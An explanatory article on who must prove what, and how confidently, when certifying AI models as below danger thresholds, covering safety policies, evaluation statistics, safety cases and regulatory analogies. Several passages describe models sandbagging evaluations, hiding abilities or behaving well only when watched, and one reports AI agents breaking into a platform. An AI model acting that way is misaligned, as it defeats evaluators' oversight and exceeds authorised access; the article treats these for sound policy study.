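# Burden of proof and statistical confidence in certifying AI models as below danger thresholds

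## What it means to certify a model as below a danger threshold

Certifying an AI model as below a danger threshold means deciding, based on tests, that the model lacks a particular dangerous ability or has too little of it to warrant special measures. The companies that build the models now mostly make this decision themselves, though a government agency or an outside auditor could make it instead. Whoever decides must answer a yes-or-no question from a limited set of test results, which may not be enough to settle it.

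Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, found that nine of the twelve define capability thresholds and that eight set conditions for halting development.

### Danger thresholds

A danger threshold is a level of a specified ability above which whoever sets the threshold thinks a model needs stronger safeguards or must not proceed. Companies agree most closely on thresholds for biological weapons. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum, describes its members' thresholds as slight variations on the idea that a model crosses the threshold when it significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or use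 a biological weapon, compared with the other resources open to them. A model is above the threshold if it supplies much of what a trained specialist would, but not if it only repeats what is in a library.

Whether a model falls below the threshold depends heavily on what counts as "significantly", and the Forum concedes that developers must use judgment in deciding this. They also have to choose what to compare the model with. As of May 2025, OpenAI measured the extra help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measured it against the online resources of 2023. Fixing the year keeps the baseline from shifting as tools improve, though it may become a poor comparison once the world has changed.

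The other standard example is AI research itself. A model that greatly speeds up the building of better models could bring every other danger sooner. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic counts this threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Doubling means making two years' worth of normal progress in one. If models normally improved ninefold a year on some measure of effective scale, they would instead improve something like 81-fold.

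A developer can still release a model that crosses a danger threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model above the company's lower biological threshold, which concerns help to people with basic technical training. The card places the model below the higher threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts a team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic held that judgment "with some uncertainty". It released a version with extra safeguards for general use and kept the less restricted version for vetted users.

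### Gates

A gate is a point at which someone must certify that a model is below the danger thresholds before it is released or trained further. The familiar gate comes just before release. For example, OpenAI commits in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy a model that has reached the framework's thresholds until it has built sufficient safeguards, so it must first determine whether the model has reached them.

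Certification can also be required before training. Suppose governments, or the leading companies by agreement, had halted all training above some amount of computing power. They would need a rule for resuming, and an obvious candidate is that a developer may train a larger model only after someone has certified its current largest one. This rule would require stronger evidence than certifying a model for release, because the permission covers a model that hasn't been trained yet and so can't be tested. The certifier needs either a forecast of the larger model's abilities or a safety margin, meaning a required distance between the current model's measured ability and the threshold.

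Margins of this sort have been hard to establish. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", room for a model to grow before it reached the threshold. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. It had relied on observation and rough estimates (Anthropic, 2026).

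In August 2026, OpenAI made further training conditional on safety evidence. Its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and early tests suggested that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the company's highest level of cyberattack ability. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) was on hold while it did smaller runs and gathered more evidence that its models behave as intended and its safeguards work. It did not require evidence that a dangerous ability was absent. OpenAI also set the conditions itself and decides when they have been met.

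### Evaluation and elicitation

The evidence at a gate comes largely from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Evaluators can't test the worst abilities directly. They will not, for example, let an amateur try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they use proxies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of checking whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. A closer proxy is a human uplift trial, in which people attempt a difficult task with the model's help and evaluators measure how far they get.

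Even detailed test results may not settle whether a model is below a threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes Anthropic's account of a biological exercise with a later model, Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the exercise's submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier Claude model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic judged the model below its higher biological threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but asks what number would have changed the verdict, a fair question because the threshold is defined in words rather than as a score. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to weigh several evaluations together because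 a single one is unlikely to be enough, but it acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination would be.

A model's score also depends on how hard testers try to draw out its best performance, using prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. This work is called elicitation, and testers can easily do too little of it. Anthropic reported in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering, and best-of-N, in which testers take many answers and keep the best. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

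A model's success at a dangerous task is stronger evidence about its ability than a failure is. Success shows that the model can do at least that much, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes as a lower bound. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the way to bring it out.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false pass occurs when a model is certified as below a danger threshold but is in fact above it. For example, a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon might be released to the public with safeguards designed for a less capable model. A false failure occurs when a model is refused certification even though it is below every threshold. This error doesn't enable an attack, but it stops or slows useful work and denies access to people with legitimate purposes.

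Caution has drawbacks too, though lesser ones. OpenAI reports that tightening its security in the summer of 2026 caused great cost and delay in its research, and estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Anthropic chose a wider margin for its cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, and accepts that they will block some harmless requests. No one knows whether the caution was unnecessary in either case. When a harmless model wrongly fails, the error rarely comes to light, because no one sees how the model would have behaved if it had passed.

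With a fixed body of evidence, a stricter rule reduces false passes and increases false failures. Better evidence can reduce both. How strict the rule should be depends on how many times worse one error is than the other, a quantity called the loss ratio.

### Burden, standard and the duty to produce evidence

Arguments about certification often confuse the burden of proof with the standard of proof, which courts treat separately. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. In a criminal trial the burden is on the prosecution, so the accused is acquitted if the jury is left in doubt. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts usually decide on the balance of probabilities, meaning which account is more likely. Either the burden or the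 standard can be changed independently. A developer might have to prove that a model is safe, but only on the balance of probabilities, or a regulator might have to prove that it is dangerous to a very high standard.

The duty to produce evidence determines who must run the tests and hand over the results. It is separate from the burden of proof and can fall on a party that does not carry that burden. For example, a law could require a developer to test its model and disclose everything, but still let the model proceed unless a regulator proved it dangerous. California's Senate Bill 53, as reproduced in METR's survey, has a provision that requires large developers to publish a description of how they define and assess their thresholds. The provision does not set a threshold or state how sure anyone must be that a model is below it. Developers hold the model and the records, which is a good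 reason to make them produce evidence. People sometimes argue that developers should carry the burden of proof for the same reason, but it does not by itself determine who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive.

Company policies also assign the burden of proof, usually through their choice of verb. Amazon's framework, as quoted in METR's survey, provides for safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Read literally, this does not call for safeguards when the results are inconclusive. By contrast, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level of cyber capability. For that reason alone, OpenAI tightened its controls and paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet them.

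Whether a threshold counts as crossed can depend on who has to prove it and how confidently, as a dispute about Anthropic's AI-research threshold shows. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version of the report. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. Those leanings would leave the threshold uncrossed if someone had to prove a crossing on the balance of probabilities, but it is hard to see how Anthropic could have proved with high confidence that it was still below. In November Anthropic declared the threshold met based on what it expected from future models, while still assessing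 that Mythos 5.2 itself had not met it.

### Two successes in thirty attempts

A statistical test keeps the null hypothesis unless the data count strongly enough against it, so the burden of proof falls on the side that wants to reject it. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat certification as such a test. They ask when the number of successes in a given number of independent trials justifies concluding that the model's true success rate is below the threshold. They applied their method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that models lacked an ability rested on too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

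Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2 of 30 independent attempts, a rate of 6.7%. The threshold is a true success rate of 5%. The observed rate is above the threshold, but with so few attempts, luck could easily have added or removed a success or two.

The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound for this result is about 19.5%. If the true success rate were that high, a model would succeed two times or fewer in only 5% of such tests, and higher rates would make this result even less likely. The matching lower bound is about 1.2%, the rate at which two or more successes would occur in only 5% of tests. The 5% threshold lies well inside this range.

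With the same data and the same 95% confidence level, whether the model passes depends on whether danger or safety has to be proved. If danger must be proved, the null hypothesis is that the true rate is no higher than 5%, and rejecting it requires a lower bound above 5%. The lower bound is 1.2%, so the model passes. If the developer must prove safety, the null hypothesis is that the rate is 5% or more, and rejecting it requires an upper bound below 5%. The upper bound is 19.5%, so the model fails.

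With 30 attempts, five or more successes would prove that a model is above the 5% threshold, while zero to four would leave the question open. No result can prove safety, because even 30 failures in a row give an upper bound of 9.5%. If safety must be proved, even a perfectly harmless model is certain to fail this test. If danger must be proved instead, a model with a true rate of 10%, twice the threshold, would pass about 82% of the time. The result of a test this small depends mostly on which rule is used, and a larger test would reduce that dependence.

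The 95% means that if the whole test were repeated many times, at least 95% of the upper bounds computed this way would be at or above the true rate. It is not the probability that the model is safe, or that its true rate is below 19.5%. The probability that this particular model is below the threshold also depends on what one had reason to believe beforehand. After two successes in 30, someone who began by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would put the chance of a rate below 5% at about 20%. Someone who began 90% sure that the rate was 1%, and otherwise expected 10%, would put that chance at about 56%, even though both would compute the same bounds from the same data.

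The bounds apply only to the rate at which this model succeeds on tasks like these, with these testers and these tools. If a better prompt would have doubled the success rate, the bounds do not reflect that. They also do not account for dependence between attempts, such as 30 runs of one flawed prompt, which are closer to a single trial than to thirty.

### Where the three views part

One view is that developers must prove a model safe and may not go ahead while there is doubt. *Safety Cases* (2024) leans this way in requiring a large safety margin from developers who argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because later improvements to the tools around the model may make it dangerous. The opposing view is that developers may go ahead until regulators prove a model dangerous. A third view is that the burden should shift towards the developer as the evidence of danger grows. Anthropic's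 policy partly reflects this view. It accepts a fairly simple argument about the risk of sabotage by AI systems while that risk is merely plausible, and expects a fuller one as the risk becomes harder to rule out. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly holds that confidence that a model lacks an ability should fall as its results approach the threshold.

This disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about facts. Requiring developers to prove safety is a modest demand if a model's failure to show a dangerous ability in testing is strong evidence that it lacks the ability. The same requirement may amount to a ban if limited elicitation can never establish an upper limit on a model's ability. The views also differ on what should happen once tests can no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, and on how much worse a false pass is than a false failure. Because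 the developer usually runs the tests, each view must also address whether the developer's evidence can be trusted.

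## The view that developers must prove a model is safe

On this view, a developer may not release a model or train a larger one until it has shown that this is safe, and it must wait if the evidence is inconclusive. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes that regulators list the kinds of catastrophe that advanced AI might cause and set an acceptable probability for each. The developer would then have to make a positive case that its activities keep each risk below its limit, and a lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough.

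The lead author, Akash, had argued for this a year earlier in a forum post. *Reframing the burden of proof* (2023) objected to the assumption, which some people who test models seemed to share, that a company could go ahead if the testers found nothing wrong. Placing the burden of proof on developers also has some support in government. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, holds that those who release AI systems should have to prove that the systems perform as claimed and in a trustworthy way. It quotes three campaign groups that go further and think companies "should have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful".

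### Why the developer should carry the burden

Akash's main reason is the difference in stakes. Letting a dangerous model through could, at worst, permanently destroy or disempower humanity, while holding back a safe one delays its benefits by years or decades. This argument is only as strong as the premise that the model being tested might do something so terrible. Many danger thresholds concern smaller harms, such as helping a novice with a weapon. In those cases, passing a dangerous model may still be much worse than holding back a safe one, but not infinitely worse.

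Tests may also miss the dangers they are meant to detect. Akash thought that evaluations might never become reliable enough to catch nearly all the risks, especially if a model has reason to hide an ability or if the ability appears suddenly. Akash conceded that progress might be gradual and failures easy to notice, but considered it reckless to count on that.

Wasil and colleagues illustrate the point with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Hot gas had eroded seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, all of which returned safely. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, pointed out that the design did not allow for erosion and that nobody fully understood it, so the earlier flights did not guarantee that the next one would be safe. A clean result from a weak test is similarly poor evidence that an AI model is safe, although the parallel is imperfect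 because NASA had seen a defect and a clean result shows none.

Developers also know their models best, profit from releasing them and can afford to test them. Akash expected outside auditors to have less money, expertise and access. These reasons alone support requiring developers to produce evidence, but not to prove safety. The burden of proof matters because it changes developers' incentives. If they can release a model whenever its safety is uncertain, a better test can only hurt their chances of releasing it.

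In the earlier test of 30 attempts, a model with a success rate twice the 5% threshold would usually pass if danger had to be proved, so its developer has no reason to pay for a longer test that would probably catch it. If safety must be proved, the developer has to run at least 59 attempts, all of them failures, which the developer of a harmless model would want to do. This incentive to test more may be the best argument for requiring proof of safety, since it doesn't depend on the worst case being extinction.

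### What the developer would have to show

Wasil and colleagues suggest some illustrative limits. The chance that AI-enabled biological weapons lead to a major global security risk should be below 1 in 100,000, and so should the chance that AI systems escape human control. For an unexpected economic shock, they suggest 1 in 1,000. They do not specify what period these limits cover, or whether they apply to each model or to all models together. If the limit of 1 in 100,000 applied to each model, a hundred models at that limit would together carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

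Proponents of this view want much more evidence than test scores. Developers would have to show how a model behaves on many varied and hostile inputs, and that they understand its internal workings. One proposed check uses perhaps 100 models that behave identically on a chosen set of inputs, though an unknown number of them have learned to follow instructions only when someone is watching. The developer would have to identify the deceptive models using only tools that examine a model's internals. Regulators might also ask for protection against theft, a good safety culture, emergency plans and mathematical guarantees about how the model was built.

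Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that much of this evidence did not exist in 2024. Research on model internals had not produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a case for safety, and few formal guarantees covered frontier systems. A developer asked to prove a model safe would have relied mostly on tests of its behavior.

### A template for arguing that a model is incapable

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out how such tests could support a full argument. Their template, written with staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, covers part of a safety case about cyberattacks. It uses an inability argument, which holds that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. They consider this the simplest kind of safety argument, and one that developers already make implicitly when they cite test results.

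The developer starts by claiming that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. It can list the main conventional attacks and test for them, but it can't do this for attacks that nobody has thought of. For those, it must show that it will watch for them after release, revise its case if they appear, and take the model offline quickly if necessary. Goemans and colleagues admit that harm might occur before the developer can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer also can't withdraw a model that others have already downloaded.

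For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a technical non-expert uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more skilled class of attacker. The developer needs to examine at least the easiest of these scenarios, on the grounds that a model that can't carry out the easy ones is unlikely to manage the hard ones. This assumes that the same tasks are difficult for models and people, which is not always true.

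The template next uses capture-the-flag exercises as proxy tasks. Testers hide a string of characters in a computer system, and the model has to find it. The developer must argue that a model that fails these exercises would also fail to help a real attacker. The developer must also set a pass mark, ideally based on experiments that measure how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search. It then decides how to run the tests. The model might work alone, work with hints from a human, or assist volunteers through a chat window.

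A low score is weak evidence that a model is safe unless the testers have drawn out its full ability. Where the risk model involves sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning (further training on examples) until the gains become small, and to have an independent reviewer read the transcripts. They also consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Fine-tuning gives some protection against it but can fail if the training examples are poor, and a hostile state might have better examples than the testers do. To allow for ability that testers fail to draw out, Goemans and colleagues propose setting conservative thresholds, which provide a safety margin.

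The template labels each known way the argument could fail as a "defeater", which helps critics see what to challenge. It assumes some claims without support, including that insufficient effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons testers might underestimate a model. It states the overall limit on risk in words because Goemans and colleagues judged that nobody could reliably evaluate a numerical limit and that a number would suggest more rigor than the methods had.

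The template also treats each claim as simply true once the evidence supports it. Goemans and colleagues recognize that this is unrealistic and suggest assigning probabilities instead, which could change the picture considerably. Suppose the argument needs six claims:

- the list of risk models is complete
- the proxy tasks are representative
- the pass mark is right
- the ways of running the tests cover the risk
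- the testers made no material errors
- the testers drew out the model's full ability

If a safety argument depends on six claims, and each is independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is about 74%. For that chance to reach 95%, each claim would need to be about 99% likely. If any claim were false, the argument would no longer show that the model is safe, although the model might still be safe.

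The AI Security Institute thinks the template works well for models whose abilities are low enough. As test results approach the thresholds, it writes, "our confidence in this inability argument should decrease". Near a threshold, it matters more whether the tests measure the model's real ability, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is sandbagging. The developer then needs other arguments, for example that its safeguards would prevent misuse.

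So developers can meet the burden most easily for the models that least need checking. This can quickly become a problem. The template covers cyber capability, and less than two years after it was published, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's critical level in that area.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) contains a similar sketch, with a warning that such an argument might not be sufficient or sound even for near-term systems. Feakins, Habli and Morgan are more critical in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). They come from safety assurance, a field that has used safety cases for decades, and they complain that the AI versions mostly justify a finished system on the grounds that its developer can't find anything wrong with it. They say no other safety-critical industry would accept that. They want the case to begin before training and to cover decisions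 made during development, such as altering the training to limit a model's knowledge of weapons.

### Drugs, reactors and aircraft

Supporters often point out that other dangerous industries already work this way. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in *Safe before sale* (2023), cites the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as an example. Drug companies must demonstrate safety and efficacy at a series of approval gates, following a testing protocol agreed with the agency. US law requires the FDA to refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe or fail to show that it is safe. For efficacy, the law requires "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies, which has traditionally meant two trials, each statistically significant at the 5% level. There is no equivalent number for safety, and the agency instead weighs the known harms against the benefits.

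Nuclear regulators in the United States require applicants to provide "reasonable assurance" that a plant will not endanger the public. Wasil and colleagues also cite two of the regulators' numerical goals. One limits the risk of death from reactor accidents to 0.1% of certain other risks that the population faces, and the other is that a reactor design should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. An aircraft manufacturer must show that any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing is "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as roughly once in a billion flight hours.

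No manufacturer could demonstrate such a figure through test flights. Doing so with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts and how the parts back each other up. Feakins and colleagues similarly observe that aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes don't crash.

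AI developers have no comparable way to calculate the chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Like drug companies, they have to find out by testing. But a drug trial measures what happens when patients take the drug largely as directed, whereas AI developers have to anticipate people who will work hard to get more out of the model than the tests did. The comparison with other industries is a good argument that applicants can meet the burden of proof without the industry disappearing, but it doesn't show how AI developers could do so.

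### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has moved partway towards this view. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the European Commission offers a voluntary code as one way to demonstrate compliance. The drafters expected the code's safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement from the chapter's chairs on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

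The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires a company that signs it to define measurable tiers for each of the main risks, based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The company may proceed with development, release or use only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". If it can't determine this, it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again, so doubt counts against the developer, at least on paper.

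The company must also include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" and takes into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties", such as improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment, insufficient elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report justifying its decision in detail, including the margins it used and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

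This is a sensible list of what can go wrong, but the *Code of Practice* doesn't specify how large the margin should be or how confident the company must be. Risk estimates can even be expressed as a word such as "moderate". If a model failed all 30 attempts in the earlier test, a strict company would still refuse to certify it, because the test was too short. A more relaxed company could accept the result, add a paragraph about uncertainty and call its margin appropriate. The wording doesn't seem to settle which company would be right.

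The company also makes the determination itself and doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and that differences in methods and baselines make the results hard to compare. Martino Lena (2026) complains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers still partly define what "safe" means and need not disclose choices such as when they stopped testing.

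Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

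At this stage, however, some of the burden moves to the regulator. The Act lets the Commission request measures to reduce a risk where its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission needs capable staff to produce such an evaluation, and the chairs wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

### Conditions for ending a halt

A halt on AI development puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to resume, because the halt continues until someone meets the condition for ending it. The proposals published so far are vague about that condition.

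In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It said developers should build powerful systems only once people are "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable". This confidence, it added, must be well justified and increase with the size of the potential effects. That is a sensible principle for setting a standard of proof, but the letter didn't specify what standard developers should meet.

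The same institute organized the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of such systems until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Neither condition specifies a level of confidence. Consensus depends on how many scientists agree, which is different from how sure they are. The conditions leave unclear, for example, whether it would be enough for nine in ten scientists to think the chance of disaster was below 5%. Public buy-in isn't evidence of safety, though one may think the public should have a say in which risks it runs.

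The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The agreement would cap the computing power used in training until AI development can proceed without the risks of extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse. Read literally, this condition is stricter than the rules for reactors and aircraft, which tolerate a small risk. The draft gives no probability below which the parties could treat the risks as gone.

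Permission to resume would also depend on a forecast of what larger, still untrained models could do. Neither the letter nor the statement specifies how accurate that forecast would need to be.

### Whether the demand amounts to a ban

The main objection is that the demand, taken literally, would ban AI development. A developer can't try every prompt and tool, so it can never prove that none of them would bring out a dangerous ability.

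Supporters can reply that they are asking for a stated standard of evidence, not certainty. Regulators regularly approve drugs even though drug companies can't prove that a drug will never harm anyone. Wasil and colleagues ask developers to keep risks below a limit, which a developer could in principle do, so the reply answers the objection as a matter of logic.

In practice, this view answers only part of the question, because a standard of proof helps only if someone states it and an available test can meet it. The limits in *Affirmative safety* are illustrations, the EU code goes no further than "appropriate", and the halt proposals give no level of confidence. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a newsletter article, criticizes this gap, asking "what safety means, who defines it, and how long the proof takes". It also argues that any safety evaluation should count the benefits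 lost to delay. Goemans and colleagues leave these benefits out of their analysis because they assume someone else has already weighed them in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

Whether the available tests could meet a strict standard depends on the model. If a model fails easy tasks after a serious effort at elicitation, an inability argument may well be good enough, and requiring proof then adds expense but does not amount to a ban. The argument becomes unreliable when a model's results are close to a threshold. The developer might still get permission to release such a model by showing that its safeguards work, but that would not certify the model as below the threshold. Where the rules require that certification, the demand for proof amounts to a ban until testing improves.

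Some supporters would accept this. Akash conceded in 2023 that researchers could not yet say concretely what evidence would show a model to be safe beyond reasonable doubt, and wanted to err on the side of caution until they could. This position is coherent, but its holders should admit that for some models they are proposing a ban of unknown length.

An unstated standard can also make approval too easy. A regulator under pressure to approve a popular product might accept a long document in place of good evidence. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", and Feakins and colleagues worry that it could happen with AI safety cases. To avoid both outcomes, the regulator would have to publish which results count as a pass before the developer runs the tests.

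## The view that regulators must prove a model is dangerous

On this view, a developer may train or release a model unless a public authority shows that it is dangerous, and inconclusive evidence counts in the developer's favor. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, describes the purest form, in which the government leaves AI to the market, and names the libertarian writer Adam Thierer as a defender. Thierer uses the phrase "permissionless innovation" to mean that people may try new technologies by default, and anyone who wants to stop them has to make the case that serious harm would follow. Most people who lean this way on AI allow some exceptions and mainly oppose prior approval, in which nobody may release a model until the government agrees.

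### The arguments against prior approval

The oldest argument is that a ban needs a reason because it takes away people's freedom to make or sell something. Failure to rule out harm is a poor reason, since nobody can rule out harm from anything. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favors some regulation but concedes that government action can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. He wants rules to impose the least burden needed to achieve their purpose. The argument is strongest when the people taking a risk are the ones who would suffer from it, but if a model helps someone release a pathogen, most of the victims will have had no say in the model's release.

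Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, worried in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that early regulation would lock in a bad arrangement and bring about the outcome it was meant to prevent. According to *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, a summary of the interview, he thinks people may bet on their own forecasts, but a government needs considerably more certainty before it imposes a forecast on millions. He made exceptions for transparency rules, whistleblower protection, and biosecurity and cybersecurity where specific technical solutions exist. Most danger thresholds concern biological weapons or cyberattacks, so the exceptions cover many of the same risks, although Ball seems to have had technical defenses in mind, not the approval of models.

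Uncertainty about forecasts doesn't obviously favor developers, because things can turn out worse than expected as well as better. Winter and Bullock point out that the International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power for over a decade, and that epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu. Ball therefore needs the further premise that a bad rule is harder to undo than a bad release. This is plausible if the company can switch the model off, but not if people have already downloaded it.

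Critics of prior approval also expect officials to reject too many products. An official who approves a harmful product gets the blame, while one who rejects a good product rarely does, because nobody can identify the people it would have helped. Economists have long made this complaint about drug regulators. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* criticizes people who write about AI risk for describing the dangers at length and the benefits only in platitudes. Ball (2026), in *Leviathan Waking*, illustrates the point with a parable about a country without a drug regulator. In it, a company releases a drug that could save millions of lives, a handful of patients are hospitalized, and the government bans the drug indefinitely.

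Later in June 2026, Ball described the commercial costs of delay in an essay titled *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do*. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he argues that AI companies have only a few months after a release before competition squeezes their margins, so each week of waiting reduces the time they have to recover their costs. He adds that investors assume a nearly global market, and that nobody builds $100 billion data centers to serve 100 government-approved companies. OpenAI, which gains from early releases, has since hired Ball to build a policy team, as he announced on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

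Officials may well neglect benefits that nobody has seen yet, but companies neglect costs that fall on other people, and they can complain loudly about delay. When the government forced a popular model off the market in June 2026, customers noticed within hours, and the order lasted 18 days. The concern about neglected benefits applies more to a model that the public has never used.

Proving that a model is safe also costs money. A large developer can pay for hundreds of test runs, outside reviewers and lawyers, but a start-up or university laboratory may not be able to, so an approval system could protect the companies it was meant to restrain. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has campaigned on this theme under the name "Little Tech" since 2024. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests avoiding part of this problem by writing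 laws that cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. If a legislature can exempt small firms, their difficulties are a weak reason to relieve large firms of the burden of proof. But the exemption would fail if a small firm could cheaply build a dangerous model, for example by modifying one that someone else had published.

### Benzene and asbestos

American courts have often made regulators justify their restrictions. Two cases about toxic substances show what this can require and what happened afterwards.

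Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had strong evidence of harm at high exposures but little at 10 parts per million. Its policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless industry showed otherwise, and to set the limit as low as feasible. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. No opinion had a majority, but four justices held that OSHA first had to show that the existing level more likely than not posed a significant risk.

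Justice Stevens, writing for the four, gave a rough idea of what "significant" meant. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not count, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might well. OSHA did not need scientific certainty. It could even use assumptions that erred toward overprotection, as long as reputable scientific thought supported them.

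The agency has to show only that a significant risk probably exists, not that harm will probably occur. A similar AI law could let a regulator stop a model that probably added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe, even though the model would almost certainly do no damage. The earlier result of two successes in 30 attempts could not prove danger at 95% confidence, but it might be enough on the balance of probabilities. Someone who began by treating every success rate as equally likely would put the chance of a rate above the threshold at about 80%.

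OSHA then estimated the risk and, in 1987, issued the same limit of 1 part per million. It calculated that a working lifetime at the old level would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers. The ruling had led OSHA to produce better evidence, but workers had gone without the protection for nine years. Justice Marshall had warned in dissent that the decision made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. OSHA later tried to save time by setting limits for 428 substances at once, but a federal appeals court struck down all of them in 1992, partly because the agency had not shown a significant risk for each one.

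The asbestos ruling was harsher. In 1989, after ten years of work, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided to phase out almost all asbestos products under the Toxic Substances Control Act. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), although no one seriously doubted that asbestos kills. The statute required the EPA to choose the least burdensome rule that would give adequate protection, and the court held that the agency should have started with the mildest option and worked up, weighing the costs and benefits of each. The court also found that the EPA had paid too little attention to the dangers of substitutes. By the agency's own figures, banning some products would have cost $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives.

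The EPA banned no other existing chemical under that provision before Congress rewrote the law in 2016 and removed the "least burdensome" requirement. In 2024, the agency banned the last type of asbestos still in use. So a weak rule can also be hard to change, which Ball's argument about bad arrangements tends to leave out.

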